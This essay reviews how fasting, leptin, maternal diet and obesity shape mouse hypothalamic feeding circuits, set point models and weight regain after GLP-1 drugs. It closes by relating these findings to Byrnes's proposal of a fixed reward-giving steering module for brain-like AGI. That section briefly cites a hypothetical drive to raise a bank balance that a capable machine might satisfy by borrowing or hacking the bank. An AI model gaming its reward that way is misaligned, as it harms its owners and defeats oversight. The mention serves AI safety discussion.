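The first two of the four questions about learning in a controller are whether the change is acquired and where it is stored. The plasticity caused by fasting is acquired, and slice recordings locate it directly, at the synapses onto AgRP neurons and onto their targets. The learned response to food cues is harder to locate because it could be stored almost anywhere upstream.

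The difficulty is the third question, how many independent values the synapses hold. Every trigger in these experiments is a state of the body or a substitute for one: a fast, a hormone, or stimulation of neurons that respond to weight loss. The synapses return to their earlier state when the body recovers. They seem to record that the animal has been short of energy and has not yet made up the deficit, which takes one value, or a few if different connections recover at different speeds. A mouse with ten times as many of these synapses would know no more about where to find food. In Byrnes's terms, the synapses look like idiosyncratic mutable variables.

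This conclusion holds even though NMDA receptors can selectively strengthen the synapses that were active while the AgRP neuron was firing. Their role depends on what the active inputs represent. If the active input signals weight loss, as the TRH neurons seem to, the result is a stronger weight-loss signal. The same receptors could store an association if some inputs to AgRP neurons signaled the smell of one food and others signaled the smell of another.

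One result from the 2021 work comes closer to associative learning. The researchers trained hungry mice to find food in one arm of a maze, then fed them freely for a day before cutting brain slices. In part of the thalamus, neurons that receive input from AgRP cells had smaller excitatory currents than in untrained mice. Silencing the AgRP axons there during training prevented the mice from learning which arm held food. But the study compared the trained mice with naive mice, rather than with equally hungry mice that had explored the same maze with food in unpredictable places, so hunger or exploration could have caused the difference in currents. Even if training caused it, the change was in the thalamus rather than the hypothalamus.

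To show that AgRP neurons store associations, researchers would need to find synaptic changes tied to particular cues. They could give hungry mice two odours, only one of them followed by food, and label the input neurons that respond to each odour so that light can activate the two sets separately. They would then cut brain slices and compare the currents each set produces in the same AgRP neurons. Fasting and hormones should affect both sets alike. If only the connection from the food odour had changed, and it changed back when the researchers swapped which odour predicted food, the synapses would be storing what the mouse had learned about each odour.

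## How leptin wires feeding circuits after birth

In a newborn mouse, the arcuate nucleus contains AgRP and POMC neurons, but most of their axons have not yet reached the rest of the hypothalamus. These axons grow during the first weeks of life with help from leptin. A mouse that lacks leptin in infancy has sparse connections as an adult, and later leptin treatment does little to restore them. Fasting strengthens synapses in an existing circuit, and when leptin rapidly alters synapses in adults, it also acts on axons that are already in place.

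### A surge that does not restrain eating

In mouse pups, leptin rises far beyond what their body fat would predict. Skowronski, Shaulson and colleagues (2021), in *The postnatal leptin surge in mice is variable*, took blood from pups up to three times a week and found that leptin peaked at around day 10 after birth. At that peak, the pups had much more leptin in their blood than eight-week-old mice with 3.5 times as much fat.

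Yet pups go on drinking all the milk they can get. According to Bouret and Simerly (2004), in *Minireview*, leptin injections do not significantly change how much mice eat in their first two weeks or so, and mice that cannot make leptin weigh the same as their littermates until the second week. This insensitivity to leptin suits pups because they have to grow quickly.

The missing axons help to explain it. In mice, arcuate axons reach the dorsomedial nucleus on about day 6, the paraventricular nucleus between days 8 and 10, and the lateral hypothalamus on day 12. Injected leptin activates arcuate cells as early as day 6, but it has a large effect in the paraventricular nucleus only from day 10 and in the lateral hypothalamus only from day 16. Arcuate neurons can therefore detect leptin before they can pass the signal on.

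Leptin's effect on AgRP neurons also changes with age. Skowronski and colleagues cite recordings in which leptin excited these neurons in the second week of life but inhibited them by day 30. De Solis, Baquero and colleagues (2016) report in *Postnatal undernutrition delays a key step* that other inputs to these neurons are also almost entirely excitatory while pups are suckling.

### What happens without leptin

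The surge occurs while the arcuate axons are growing, which suggested that leptin might promote their growth. Bouret, Draper and Simerly (2004), in *Trophic Action of Leptin on Hypothalamic Neurons That Regulate Feeding*, tested this in leptin-deficient *ob/ob* mice. They labelled arcuate axons with a dye that spreads along the cell membrane. On day 12, normal mice had many of these axons in the paraventricular nucleus, while their *ob/ob* littermates had almost none. On day 60, the *ob/ob* mice still had fewer axons in every major target of the arcuate nucleus.

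Daily leptin injections from day 4 to day 12 raised the density of axons in the paraventricular nucleus to about the normal level. In adult *ob/ob* mice, 20 days of treatment starting on day 60 left the density of AgRP and POMC fibres below normal. This comparison alone does not show when the sensitive period ends, because the two treatments were nearly seven weeks apart.

Leptin probably acts directly on arcuate neurons. It made axons grow from pieces of arcuate tissue in a dish, where no other part of the brain could influence them. In *ob/ob* mice, the axons running from the dorsomedial nucleus to the paraventricular nucleus looked normal, although many dorsomedial cells have leptin receptors. Those axons grow before the leptin surge peaks, so they may not need it.

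The sparse wiring does not by itself explain why *ob/ob* mice become obese, because they also lack leptin as adults. Large doses of leptin make adult *ob/ob* mice eat less, even though their arcuate axons remain sparse. Bouret and Simerly suggest that the signal may travel through the intact dorsomedial pathway instead.

The experiment also does not show whether the amount of leptin matters to the growing axons. More leptin might produce denser wiring, or any reasonable amount might be enough. Comparing no leptin with plenty cannot distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would have to give *ob/ob* pups several doses and see whether the density of their axons rose with the dose.

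### Litter size and the mother's diet

The leptin surge varies with how well a pup is fed. Skowronski and colleagues moved newborn mice between mothers to create litters of different sizes. Pups in litters of three, which had more milk each, were exposed to 2.4 times as much leptin between days 6 and 17 as pups in normal litters of seven or eight. In litters of 11 or 12, exposure was 40 per cent lower than normal and the peak came three days later, although the lower exposure was not significant in a second set of mice. Pups whose mothers began a high-fat diet on the day they gave birth also had 2.4 times the normal exposure. Extra fat accounted for only part of these increases.

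The effect of a larger surge on the adult is less clear. Skowronski's group had earlier used a genetic switch to raise leptin in mouse pups for three weeks, and the mice later gained more weight on a high-fat diet. Other laboratories found a similar effect when they injected leptin in infancy. But rodents that swallowed extra leptin while suckling weighed less as adults. Skowronski and colleagues suggest that swallowed leptin may work through the gut instead of the developing brain. However, *Oral Leptin Treatment in Suckling Rats Ameliorates Detrimental Effects* cites evidence that leptin passes from a young rat's stomach into its blood, so the two routes may overlap. Differences in dose could also explain the conflicting results.

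Vogt, Paeger and colleagues (2014) examined both wiring and adult weight in *Neonatal insulin action impairs hypothalamic neurocircuit formation*. They fed female mice either chow or a high-fat diet before and during pregnancy, then switched half of each group to the other diet when they gave birth. All the pups ate chow from weaning until they were eight weeks old. Among males that stayed on chow, only those whose mothers had switched from chow to the high-fat diet were heavier than the rest throughout adult life. They also had more fat and poorer control of blood glucose. Females from the same litters became fatter only if they ate a high-fat diet themselves.

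The mother's diet left the males with fewer fibres from AgRP and POMC neurons in the paraventricular nucleus, the dorsomedial nucleus and the lateral hypothalamus. The males still had normal numbers of both kinds of neuron, and their POMC neurons fired at a normal rate.

The mothers' milk contained extra insulin and glucose, and their pups had high insulin levels. To test whether insulin had disrupted the wiring, Vogt and colleagues deleted its receptor from POMC neurons. This restored POMC fibres in the rear part of the paraventricular nucleus, which helps control the internal organs, and the mice handled glucose normally. It did not restore the fibres elsewhere or make the mice less fat, so insulin explains only part of the effect of the mother's diet.

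Vogt and colleagues conclude that the suckling period is the most sensitive. This fits when the axons grow, but it doesn't explain why a mother's high-fat diet had less effect when she had also eaten it during pregnancy. A mismatch between her diets before and after birth may also matter. Dearden, Buller and colleagues (2020), in *Maternal obesity causes fetal hypothalamic insulin resistance*, found that obesity in the mother also altered the hypothalamus before birth.

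Findings also differ on the direction of the change. Kelley, Verlezza and colleagues (2020), in *Increased Hypothalamic Projections to the Lateral Hypothalamus and Responses to Leptin*, found that ten-day-old rats whose mothers ate a high-fat diet had more hypothalamic axons in part of the lateral hypothalamus, whereas Vogt's mice had fewer AgRP and POMC fibres there at eight weeks. The studies differed in species, age and labelling method. The axons might also arrive early in these animals and end up sparse, but researchers would have to follow the same pathway from infancy to adulthood to find out.

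### Denser wiring does not mean a leaner animal

Experiments with ghrelin make it even harder to predict an adult's weight from its wiring. Skowronski and colleagues describe work by Steculorum and others, who either gave mouse pups extra ghrelin or blocked its action. The two treatments had opposite effects on fibre density, but both produced heavier adults.

| Early condition | AgRP and POMC fibres in the paraventricular nucleus | Adult mice |
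|---|---|---|
| No leptin | Fewer | Very obese, but still without leptin |
| Mother began a high-fat diet at birth | Fewer | Heavier on chow (males only) |
| Extra ghrelin | Fewer | Heavier |
| Ghrelin blocked | More | Heavier |

Both ghrelin treatments raised the proportion of AgRP fibres, so one possible explanation is that weight depends on the balance between the two kinds of fibre. Vogt and colleagues found reductions in both kinds, so their results do not obviously fit.

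Oxytocin also helps these circuits mature, according to *Oxytocin neurons drive melanocortin circuit maturation via vesicle release*. Animals whose oxytocin receptors were blocked soon after birth ate more but carried less fat. Each of these hormones also acts on other tissues, so a change in adult weight may not come from the arcuate axons.

### From mice to people

A human baby's arcuate projections are much more developed at birth than a mouse's. In people, these connections form mainly during the last third of pregnancy, so the equivalent of a mouse's suckling period occurs in the womb. Leptin also rises in the fetus during pregnancy, and several studies that Skowronski and colleagues cite found levels at birth up to 13 times higher than a few days later.

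The mouse experiments are therefore a poor guide to breastfeeding. They are more relevant to late pregnancy, when diabetes in the mother can raise the baby's insulin. Skowronski and colleagues also point out that children born after their mother's weight-loss surgery are less often obese than their older siblings. This fits an effect in the womb, but the surgery may also change what the family eats.

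### Losing neurons early and late

The same weeks of growth help to explain a finding by Luquet and colleagues in 2005. Mice almost stopped eating if they lost their AgRP neurons as adults, but not if they lost them as newborns. Arcuate axons reach their first hypothalamic targets at around day 6, so cells that die soon after birth have hardly begun to influence the rest of the circuit, which can then develop without them. When the cells die in adulthood, the brain loses an input it has relied on for months.

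The experiment does not show how the young mice compensate. The surviving AgRP neurons might do more, other neurons might drive eating instead, or the target cells might adapt to need less inhibition. Injury from the sudden cell death may also have made the adults worse, in which case the young mice had less to compensate for than the 2005 results suggest.

Compensation is also incomplete. Nearly a third of the mice that had lost about half of these neurons as newborns died on a restricted feeding schedule. A mouse that seems healthy after losing a cell type or gene at birth may therefore still need it in harder conditions, and a normal appetite does not prove that the cells are unimportant in ordinary adults.

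### Choosing the cell types before birth

Before arcuate neurons can grow axons, they have to become AgRP neurons, POMC neurons or another type. In *Developmental reprogramming in melanocortin neurons modulates diet-induced obesity in mice*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 54 per cent of adult AgRP neurons come from young cells that once had the *Pomc* gene switched on. The gene *Otp* causes the change. None of these young cells made the Otp protein on day 13.5 of gestation, but a day later about a third did, and some had begun to turn into AgRP neurons. That was roughly five days before birth and two weeks before the peak of the leptin surge.

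Xu and colleagues deleted *Otp* from the young cells. The mice grew up with fewer AgRP neurons and more of one type of POMC neuron. They weighed the same as controls on chow, but females gained less weight and fat on a high-fat diet because they did not overeat when first given it. The effect in males was small and not statistically clear. Oestrogen seems to account for this sex difference, since females lost their protection when their ovaries were removed.

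Chen Liu, who led the work, said in UT Southwestern's *Developmental ‘switch’ in brain may shape lifelong obesity risk* (2026) that it could help explain how the brain establishes "lifelong metabolic set points". But the experiment does not show that the altered mice had a different set point. Their weight was normal on chow, and a weaker urge to overeat rich food could keep them leaner without changing their set point.

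The switch seems to work only during one period. When Xu and colleagues forced adult POMC neurons to make Otp, the cells reduced their *Pomc* activity but did not turn into AgRP neurons.

These results also make Vogt's insulin experiment harder to interpret. Vogt and colleagues deleted the insulin receptor from every cell that had ever switched on *Pomc*, which would include many AgRP neurons and other cells. The restored fibres did belong to POMC neurons, but the improvement in glucose control could have come partly from other cell types.

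Deleting a gene shows that the gene matters, but it doesn't rule out an effect of nutrition. Nobody has yet tested whether the mother's diet affects the *Otp* switch, though Liu's group plans to do so next. The review *The long-term impact of obesity in pregnancy on offspring hypothalamic feeding pathways* identifies this stage of gestation as one that maternal obesity might disrupt. For now, there is good evidence that genes direct the choice of cell type and that early nutrition affects the connections the cells make later.

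### Innate, calibrated or learned

A mouse needs no particular experience to make AgRP neurons or to send their axons to the paraventricular nucleus, so those features are innate in the ordinary sense. The density of the axons, however, probably depends on how well the pup is fed. If so, it is developmentally calibrated, meaning that early conditions set its lasting value through an inborn programme of growth.

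The pup acquires this kind of calibration and stores it in its axons. This is not associative learning, because the pup does not link leptin to any other event. Thousands of axons may grow more or less densely, but they all respond to the same few hormones in the blood. The insulin results suggest that different targets can respond differently, so the wiring may store a few values instead of one, but it could not store the smell of a particular food.

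Leptin has no useful effect on a pup's eating at first, but develops one as the axons reach their targets and the neurons mature. The arcuate circuit resembles a system that learns from scratch in that one respect, but the pup does not have to practise eating less or find out what happens when it does.

Some of the changes may be damage rather than calibration. A mouse without leptin lacks a hormone that every normal pup has, so its sparse wiring may not be an adjustment to anything. Smaller changes within the normal range would be better evidence of calibration, especially if they helped the animal cope with the conditions it met as a pup.

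Vogt's heavier males are the best candidates here for a change in the body weight the brain defends, because they ate the same chow as the other mice and stayed heavier for months. The researchers did not test whether these males would return to the higher weight if they lost weight on a diet and could then eat freely.

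## How diet shifts the body weight that the brain defends

A rich diet makes many adult mice and people heavier, and those who then lose weight often regain it. One explanation is that the brain has begun to defend a higher weight. If so, experience would have changed the brain's target weight, which none of the learned cues, clocks or fasting-induced synapses clearly does. But an animal can settle at a higher weight without a change in target, and physiologists disagree about whether the brain stores a target weight at all.

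### Three models of a stable weight

Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011), in *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, calculate that a typical western European man who gains half a kilogram in a year has taken in only 0.27 per cent more energy than he used. This close match suggests that something regulates body fat, and they compare several models of how that might work.

In the set point model, which Kennedy proposed in 1953, fat tissue sends the brain a signal, and the brain compares it with a target. If the signal is below the target, the animal eats more and uses less energy until it regains the lost fat. Leptin, discovered four decades later, is the obvious candidate for the signal.

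In the settling point model, body weight has no target. Speakman and colleagues compare it to a lake that rain fills and a river drains. When more rain falls, the lake rises and water leaves faster, until outflow matches inflow at a new level. Similarly, a heavier body uses more energy. They imagine a 70-kilogram person who eats and uses about 2,900 kilocalories a day, then cuts down to about 2,150. The person loses weight and so uses less energy, until expenditure also falls to 2,150. If the person goes back to the old diet, weight climbs back to 70 kilograms. This happens without the body storing 70 kilograms as a target, though an observer could easily conclude that the body had defended that weight.

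In the dual intervention point model, body weight has a lower and an upper limit. Weight varies between them with food supply and habits, and physiology resists strongly only at the limits. Speakman argues that the risk of starvation shaped the lower limit and the risk of being eaten shaped the upper one. Once human ancestors had fire and weapons, predators mattered less, so the upper limit could drift by chance and now differs widely between people.

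| Model | After forced weight loss | After a long period on a rich diet |
|---|---|---|
| Set point | The animal overeats until it regains the lost fat | Weight gain meets resistance, and the animal returns to its old weight on plain food unless the target has moved |
| Settling point | Weight returns only because the animal resumes its old intake | Weight rises to a new level and falls again when the diet ends |
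| Upper and lower limits | Little resistance until weight reaches the lower limit | Weight drifts up to the upper limit, then stops |

The Minnesota Experiment, which Keys and colleagues reported in 1950, is hard to reconcile with a purely passive settling point. Volunteers on a very low-calorie diet lost a quarter of their weight. When the restriction ended, they regained weight so quickly that they must have been overeating, not just resuming their old habits.

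Animals also resist gaining weight. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* describes experiments in which animals received extra calories through a tube. The animals ate less by choice, and kept eating less after the tube feeding stopped until they returned to their earlier weight. Two rhesus monkeys ate nothing for up to 35 days. But according to *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation*, nobody knows how the body keeps its weight below an upper limit.

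A fixed set point cannot explain why obesity has become so much more common since the 1980s. Some researchers reply that the set point has risen. Speakman and colleagues object that a set point that changes with marriage, social class or television is no longer "set". This is partly a dispute about a word, since the body could still defend a set point that moves, just as a thermostat holds a new temperature after someone turns the dial. But a movable set point is hard to test, because it can be made to fit any weight after the fact. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* found no consensus on which model applies to people.

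### What a lost kilogram does to appetite

It is difficult to measure how strongly the body resists weight loss, because dieters know they are dieting, and what they eat reflects willpower as well as hunger. Polidori, Sanghvi and colleagues (2016), in *How Strongly Does Appetite Counter Weight Loss*, avoided this problem by studying 153 patients who took canagliflozin, a diabetes drug that makes the kidneys excrete glucose, so the patients lost calories without being directly aware of it. The researchers used the patients' weights over a year to calculate how much they must have been eating.

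For each kilogram the patients lost, they ate about 100 kilocalories a day more than before. Their energy expenditure fell by about 25 kilocalories a day per kilogram, according to Hall (2023) in *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau after Calorie Restriction, GLP-1 Receptor Agonism*.

If someone has lost 10 kilograms, their appetite pushes them to eat 10 × 100 = 1,000 kilocalories a day more than before, while their body uses 10 × 25 = 250 fewer. To stay at the new weight, they must eat 250 kilocalories a day less than before, which means holding back 1,250 against their appetite. The same arithmetic explains why diets stop working. A person who consistently holds back 500 kilocalories a day stops losing weight after 500 ÷ (100 + 25) = 4 kilograms.

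This feedback is strong evidence against a settling point that works through energy expenditure alone. It does not show that the brain stores a target weight, because Polidori and colleagues measured weight loss relative to each patient's starting weight. That weight could have been a target, or just the point at which appetite, food and expenditure balanced.

### Three routes to the same weight

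*Rules for body fat interventions based on an operating point mechanism* represents a stable weight as the point where two lines cross. One line shows how much fat an animal ends up with at each level of food intake, and the other shows how much it chooses to eat at each level of fat. Shifting either line moves the crossing and so changes the stable weight.

An invented example shows how different changes can lead to the same place. A person has a target of 78 kilograms, but tasty food adds 250 kilocalories a day to their appetite. Each kilogram above 78 lowers their appetite by 100 kilocalories and raises their expenditure by 25. At 80 kilograms, these two effects add up to 250 and cancel the effect of the food, so weight is stable. Three separate changes could each bring the person to 83 kilograms:

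| What changes | Daily push from food (kcal) | Appetite response per kg | Target (kg) | Stable weight (kg) | Stable weight on plain food (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 250 | 100 | 78 | 80 | 78 |
| Richer food | 625 | 100 | 78 | 83 | 78 |
| Weaker feedback | 250 | 25 | 78 | 83 | 78 |
| Higher target | 250 | 100 | 81.75 | 83 | 81 |

At 83 kilograms, the person eats the same amount in all three cases, so neither weight nor food intake shows what has changed. Switching to plain food, which here adds nothing to appetite, would reveal the higher target, because weight would fall only to 81 kilograms. Forced weight loss would reveal the weaker feedback, because appetite would rise by only 25 kilocalories per kilogram lost, instead of 100.

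An animal can defend a body weight without having a stored target. Speakman and colleagues describe a computer model of eating that has no set point for intake or weight. When its designers doubled the strength of one environmental influence, simulated weight settled 7 per cent higher. The model predicts that a person who then lost weight would overeat until they had regained it.

### Hunger neurons on a high-fat diet

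Recordings from the hunger circuit might distinguish these possibilities if diet alters the circuit itself. *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat* reports recordings from mice before and after six weeks on a diet with 60 per cent of its calories from fat, and again after four more weeks on unlimited chow.

The sight of food lowered AgRP activity much less in the obese mice than it had when they were lean. Fat in the stomach and the gut hormone CCK also had less effect. A mouse's weight gain did not predict how much its responses to food or CCK had shrunk, so extra weight alone probably does not explain the change.

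After an overnight fast, these obese mice ate less than lean mice. They also ate less of the high-fat food, and only 0.36 kilocalories of unfamiliar chocolate compared with 1.36 for lean mice, so valuing ordinary chow less after weeks of richer food is unlikely to be the only reason. Stimulating their AgRP neurons with light restored their eating, which suggests that fasting no longer fully activated these neurons. The cells that AgRP neurons signal to may have changed too. In obese mice, stimulation during the meal increased eating more than stimulation beforehand, whereas in lean mice the two worked equally well.

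Returning the mice to chow reversed some of the changes:

| Measure | After four weeks back on chow |
|---|---|
| Eating after a fast | Recovered |
| AgRP response to the sight of chow | Partly recovered |
| AgRP response to the sight of high-fat food | Still weak |
| AgRP response to fat in the stomach | Still weak |
| AgRP response to CCK | Still weak |

The mice had lost only part of the weight they had gained, so the remaining changes might have faded with more time or more weight loss. But they lost that weight while eating as much chow as they liked, so at least some of their extra weight depended on the rich food rather than on a higher defended weight.

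The lasting loss of response to fat is most consistent with weaker feedback. If fat in the gut quietens the neurons less than it should, a mouse could eat more fat before feeling full. The weaker response to fasting should have the opposite effect, so the recordings alone are not enough to predict whether these changes make a mouse heavier.

Diet also affects neurons that restrain eating. *The Integrated Function of the Lateral Hypothalamus in Energy Homeostasis* describes glutamate neurons in the lateral hypothalamus that become more active during a meal and help to end it. Rossi and colleagues reported in 2019 that obesity weakens this feedback. For *Obesity dysregulates feeding-evoked response dynamics in hypothalamic satiety neurons* (2025), Porniece, Baker and colleagues recorded from neurons in the paraventricular nucleus that have the melanocortin-4 receptor while mice drank drops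 of milkshake. In mice on chow, the response to each drop grew as the meal went on. In mice on a high-fat diet, it was larger at the start but did not grow. These mice also licked less vigorously, so a high-fat diet seems to weaken the drive to eat as well as change the signals that end a meal.

### Is leptin resistance damage?

Obese animals and people have plenty of leptin but do not eat less as a result, a condition called leptin resistance. *The Arcuate Nucleus of the Hypothalamus and Metabolic Regulation* reports that a long period on a high-fat diet suppresses leptin's effects on gene activity selectively in AgRP neurons. In a simple set point model, a brain that detects less leptin than the blood contains would defend a higher level of fat, even if its internal target had not changed.

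However, leptin still affects some neurons in obese mice. *A uniquely leptin sensitive hypothalamic neuron population limits hyperphagia and weight gain*, published in March 2026, describes neurons that carry receptors for both leptin and GLP-1. After a fast, normal mice made obese by a rich diet ate about half as many calories as lean mice, and ghrelin no longer made them eat. When the researchers removed leptin signalling from these neurons, obese mice ate about as much after a fast as lean ones, and ghrelin made them eat again.

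Leptin therefore seems to actively maintain the dulled hunger of obese mice. This dulling looks more like an adaptation than damage, because it restrains eating in an animal that already has large energy stores. An adaptation like this should fade as the animal loses fat and its leptin falls, as the recovery of eating after a fast suggests. The adaptation does not obviously explain why the response to fat in the stomach stayed weak.

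### Changes around the neurons

Damage better explains some other effects of a rich diet. POMC neurons fire less in mice on a high-fat diet, and researchers have attributed this to inflammation and stress inside the cells. Inflammation could weaken satiety without storing useful information about the animal's diet.

The material between the cells changes too. Many arcuate neurons sit inside perineuronal nets, meshes of protein and sugar chains that help to stabilise the neurons' connections. The review *Orchestrating the Matrix* describes research from 2024 in which these nets built up around AgRP neurons in obese and diabetic mice because the tissue broke them down too slowly. The thickened nets blocked insulin from reaching the neurons. Dissolving the nets with an enzyme restored the neurons' response to insulin and improved the animals' metabolism.

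*Biphasic remodeling of arcuate nucleus perineuronal nets in diet-induced obese mice*, published in October 2026, reports that the nets increased for about three months on a high-fat diet, then gradually declined as obesity became more established. Weight gain, rather than the composition of the diet, seemed to drive the increase. If the nets shrink while the mice stay obese, a build-up of net material cannot be the only thing that keeps weight high. *Central neural circuits and their associated mechanisms of inter-organ crosstalk* suggests that inflammation and altered nets may turn reversible faults into permanent ones, but this is still a hypothesis.

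### Can a mouse learn an obese pattern of hunger?

The smaller AgRP response to fatty food might also be partly learned. In *Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food* (December 2025), researchers exposed young mice to sensory cues associated with fat. These mice did not develop the metabolic changes that a high-fat diet causes, but high-fat food later lowered their AgRP activity only slightly, as it does in obese mice. Four weeks on a real high-fat diet did not change this response further, but it greatly reduced the response of mice raised on ordinary chow.

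This change therefore requires neither obesity nor damage from excess fat. But the exposure came early in life, so it may have calibrated a developing circuit instead of teaching the mice what a particular smell predicts. If the mice did learn an association, extinction should restore the response to fatty food without changing the response to unrelated foods. The memory could also be upstream, in the neurons that identify the food.

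Damage, adaptation and learning can all occur in the same mouse, but they call for different treatments. An enzyme or an anti-inflammatory drug might repair damage, weight loss should reverse an adaptation to high leptin, and changing a learned response would require new experience with food. None of the three necessarily changes the target. For example, damage to a satiety pathway might only weaken feedback, while damage to the pathway that signals fat stores could have the same effect as raising the target.

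### Weight regain after stopping GLP-1 drugs

Semaglutide and tirzepatide, which imitates GIP as well as GLP-1, have let researchers study weight loss and regain in very large numbers of people. West, Scragg and colleagues (2026), in *Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management*, combined 37 studies of people who had stopped taking weight-loss drugs. Across all the drugs, people regained an average of 0.4 kilograms a month. Those who had taken semaglutide or tirzepatide had lost an average of 14.7 kilograms and regained about 0.8 kilograms a month, or 9.9 kilograms in the first year. At that rate they would return to their starting weight after a year and a half, but only one of the 37 studies followed people for more than a year after treatment.

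People in individual trials also regained weight after stopping weight-loss drugs. According to *Do Patients Receiving GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Weight Loss*, people in one semaglutide trial lost 17.3 per cent of their weight and regained 11.6 percentage points in the year after they stopped. In a tirzepatide trial, people who switched to a placebo after 36 weeks regained 14.0 per cent, while those who stayed on the drug lost a further 5.5 per cent. *Post-cessation Weight Regain After Weight Management Medications* cites a smaller regain, about 4.2 per cent, in a clinic cohort of 7,938 people.

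It is tempting to conclude that the drugs hold weight below a stored target, to which the body returns when they are gone. But Hall can reproduce the weight loss without moving or storing a target. He fitted an equation to average weights in the trials:

change in intake = −push from the treatment − feedback × change in weight

In the best fit for semaglutide, the drug lowered intake by 1,300 kilocalories a day at full dose and roughly halved the appetite feedback, from 95 to 49 kilocalories a day for each kilogram lost. Expenditure also falls by 25 kilocalories a day per kilogram, so weight should level off after a loss of about 1,300 ÷ (49 + 25) = 18 kilograms. If the feedback had stayed at 95, the loss would have been only 11 kilograms. When treatment stops, the drug no longer lowers intake and the feedback presumably recovers, so weight rises. Hall calls these estimates preliminary, and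 he had no measurements of food intake on semaglutide to check them against.

The speed of regain can also be explained without a target. By Speakman and colleagues' figures, a kilogram of fat tissue contains roughly 6,600 kilocalories. A person who has lost 14.7 kilograms uses about 370 fewer kilocalories a day than before, so if they went back to their old diet, they would regain about 11 kilograms in a year. If they ate as much as the feedback in Polidori's patients would drive them to eat, they would regain about 14 kilograms in six months. The observed regain, 9.9 kilograms in a year, is much closer to the first prediction. This rough calculation does not show that appetite stays normal, since many people may be hungry but eat less than they want. One study in *Dietary and Behavioral Strategies for Weight Loss and Weight Loss Maintenance* found that ghrelin was still 16 per cent above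 its original level after people had kept weight off for a year.

People also regained weight about 0.3 kilograms a month faster after stopping weight-loss drugs than after ending diet and exercise programmes, regardless of how much they had lost. A University of Oxford news release (2026) suggests a learning-based explanation, that people on the drugs have not had to practise changing their diet. The sudden return of appetite could explain the faster regain equally well.

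Regain shows that spending several months at a lower weight usually doesn't make that weight the new stable one. Longer treatment might do more. *Trajectory of weight regain after cessation of GLP-1 receptor agonists* describes a study of the older drug exenatide in which people regained less after a second course of 104 weeks than after a first course of 52. Their target weight may have slowly fallen, or they may have learned new habits. The review also found negligible regain in a study that kept people on a low-carbohydrate diet after they stopped treatment, so the food they return to matters as well.

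Weight regain also cannot show whether years of rich food had raised the target. People return towards the weight they had just before treatment, in the same surroundings and with the same food, so either a higher target or the unchanged diet could explain the regain. Researchers could test this better in mice by keeping some on a rich diet for months, giving them and lean littermates unlimited chow until both groups' weights were stable, then raising and lowering each mouse's weight. If the formerly obese mice returned to a higher weight than their littermates after both gain and loss, on the same chow and with equally strong changes in appetite, neither food nor weaker feedback could easily explain the difference. Experience would then have changed the weight that the animals defend, although the result would not show whether their brains store that weight as a number.

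## What this means for a fixed steering module in artificial intelligence

Some AI researchers think that future machines will, or should, be divided the way Byrnes thinks the brain is. A large system would learn, while a separate module with rules written by the designers would send it rewards and corrections. The hypothalamus is the main biological model for such a module, so evidence that it changes with experience is relevant to the proposal.

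### A slot for the reward function

Byrnes writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI) built on learning principles like the brain's. AGI means machines that could do everything people do with their minds. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he argues that such a brain-like machine would build a model of the world, use it to plan, and learn from rewards. Its source code would contain a "reward function slot", where programmers could put whatever they liked.

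Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a steering module into three groups in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, revised in January 2026. Some drives, such as curiosity, may be necessary for the machine to become intelligent. Hunger, sympathy and guilt are part of human steering circuits, but a machine could be intelligent without them. Programmers could also invent drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Byrnes expects this one would work until the machine became able to borrow the money or hack the bank.

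His proposal is mainly about where a machine's goals would come from, and he does not claim to know which rules would be safe. A fixed module could hold bad goals as easily as good ones.

### How a fixed circuit can respond to a learned cue

The genome cannot connect a hunger circuit to the cortical neurons that represent strawberry gel, because those neurons come to represent it only through experience. Byrnes's solution is a set of trained predictors he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict a particular signal from the Steering Subsystem, based on what the animal is currently sensing or thinking. He places them mainly in the striatum and neighbouring regions, including part of the amygdala. According to Asterisk, he thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them.

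Byrnes explains the arrangement with digestive enzymes:

1. A predictor forecasts how much enzyme the animal will need.
2. A fixed circuit normally follows the forecast.
3. If the animal is eating and has too little enzyme, the circuit orders more, whatever the forecast. If production has continued for a long time and no food has come, the circuit stops it.
4. The difference between the forecast and what the circuit did adjusts the predictor.

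The predictor learns when the circuit overrides its forecast. As long as the circuit follows the forecast and the situation stays the same, there is no difference between the forecast and the circuit's output for the predictor to learn from.

The same steps can describe how AgRP neurons responded to strawberry gel in experiments from Betley's laboratory. When a mouse first sees the gel, the predictor forecasts no calories and AgRP activity does not change. The mouse eats, calories reach its gut, and the fixed circuit lowers AgRP activity. The forecast was wrong, so the predictor strengthens its connections from the neurons that represent the gel. At the next meal it forecasts calories, and AgRP activity falls before the first bite. If the gel at that meal has no calories, the gut detects none, and the circuit lets activity rise again, as it did in the recordings.

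The model could also explain why AgRP activity recovered when mice could see chocolate but not reach it. The circuit would stop following the prediction of food when none arrived. If the predictor learns from this correction, the sight of unreachable chocolate should have a smaller effect the next day.

Several other findings fit easily with a fixed steering module. Bnc2 neurons responded to the sight and smell of peanut butter only in mice that had eaten it, and vasopressin neurons came to respond to a water bowl over several days. In both cases, a predictor elsewhere in the brain could have learned the cue while the hypothalamic connections stayed the same. But nobody has traced a pathway from one of Byrnes's proposed predictors to AgRP neurons and shown that the learned response depends on it.

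Thirst neurons are a weaker test of Byrnes's model. They did not respond to a tone that predicted water, which Byrnes could explain by saying that their fixed circuit does not use such predictions. But the model could also have accommodated a response to the tone, so the lack of one gives it little support.

Three findings strain the model more:

- GABA neurons in the lateral hypothalamus may store some of what rats learn about food, which would put that learning on the wrong side of Byrnes's division.
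- Rats seem to time several meals with a population of clocks, which resembles neither a trained predictor nor a single counter.
- In mice that had become obese on a high-fat diet, fat in the stomach lowered AgRP activity less than before. The model relies on the gut to correct the predictors, and here the correcting signal had itself changed.

### When a forecast earns a reward

Bradford Lowell interprets the cue-triggered drop in AgRP activity as a reward and, according to Medical Xpress, thinks thirst probably works the same way. The failure to find a response to learned cues in thirst neurons makes that less likely.

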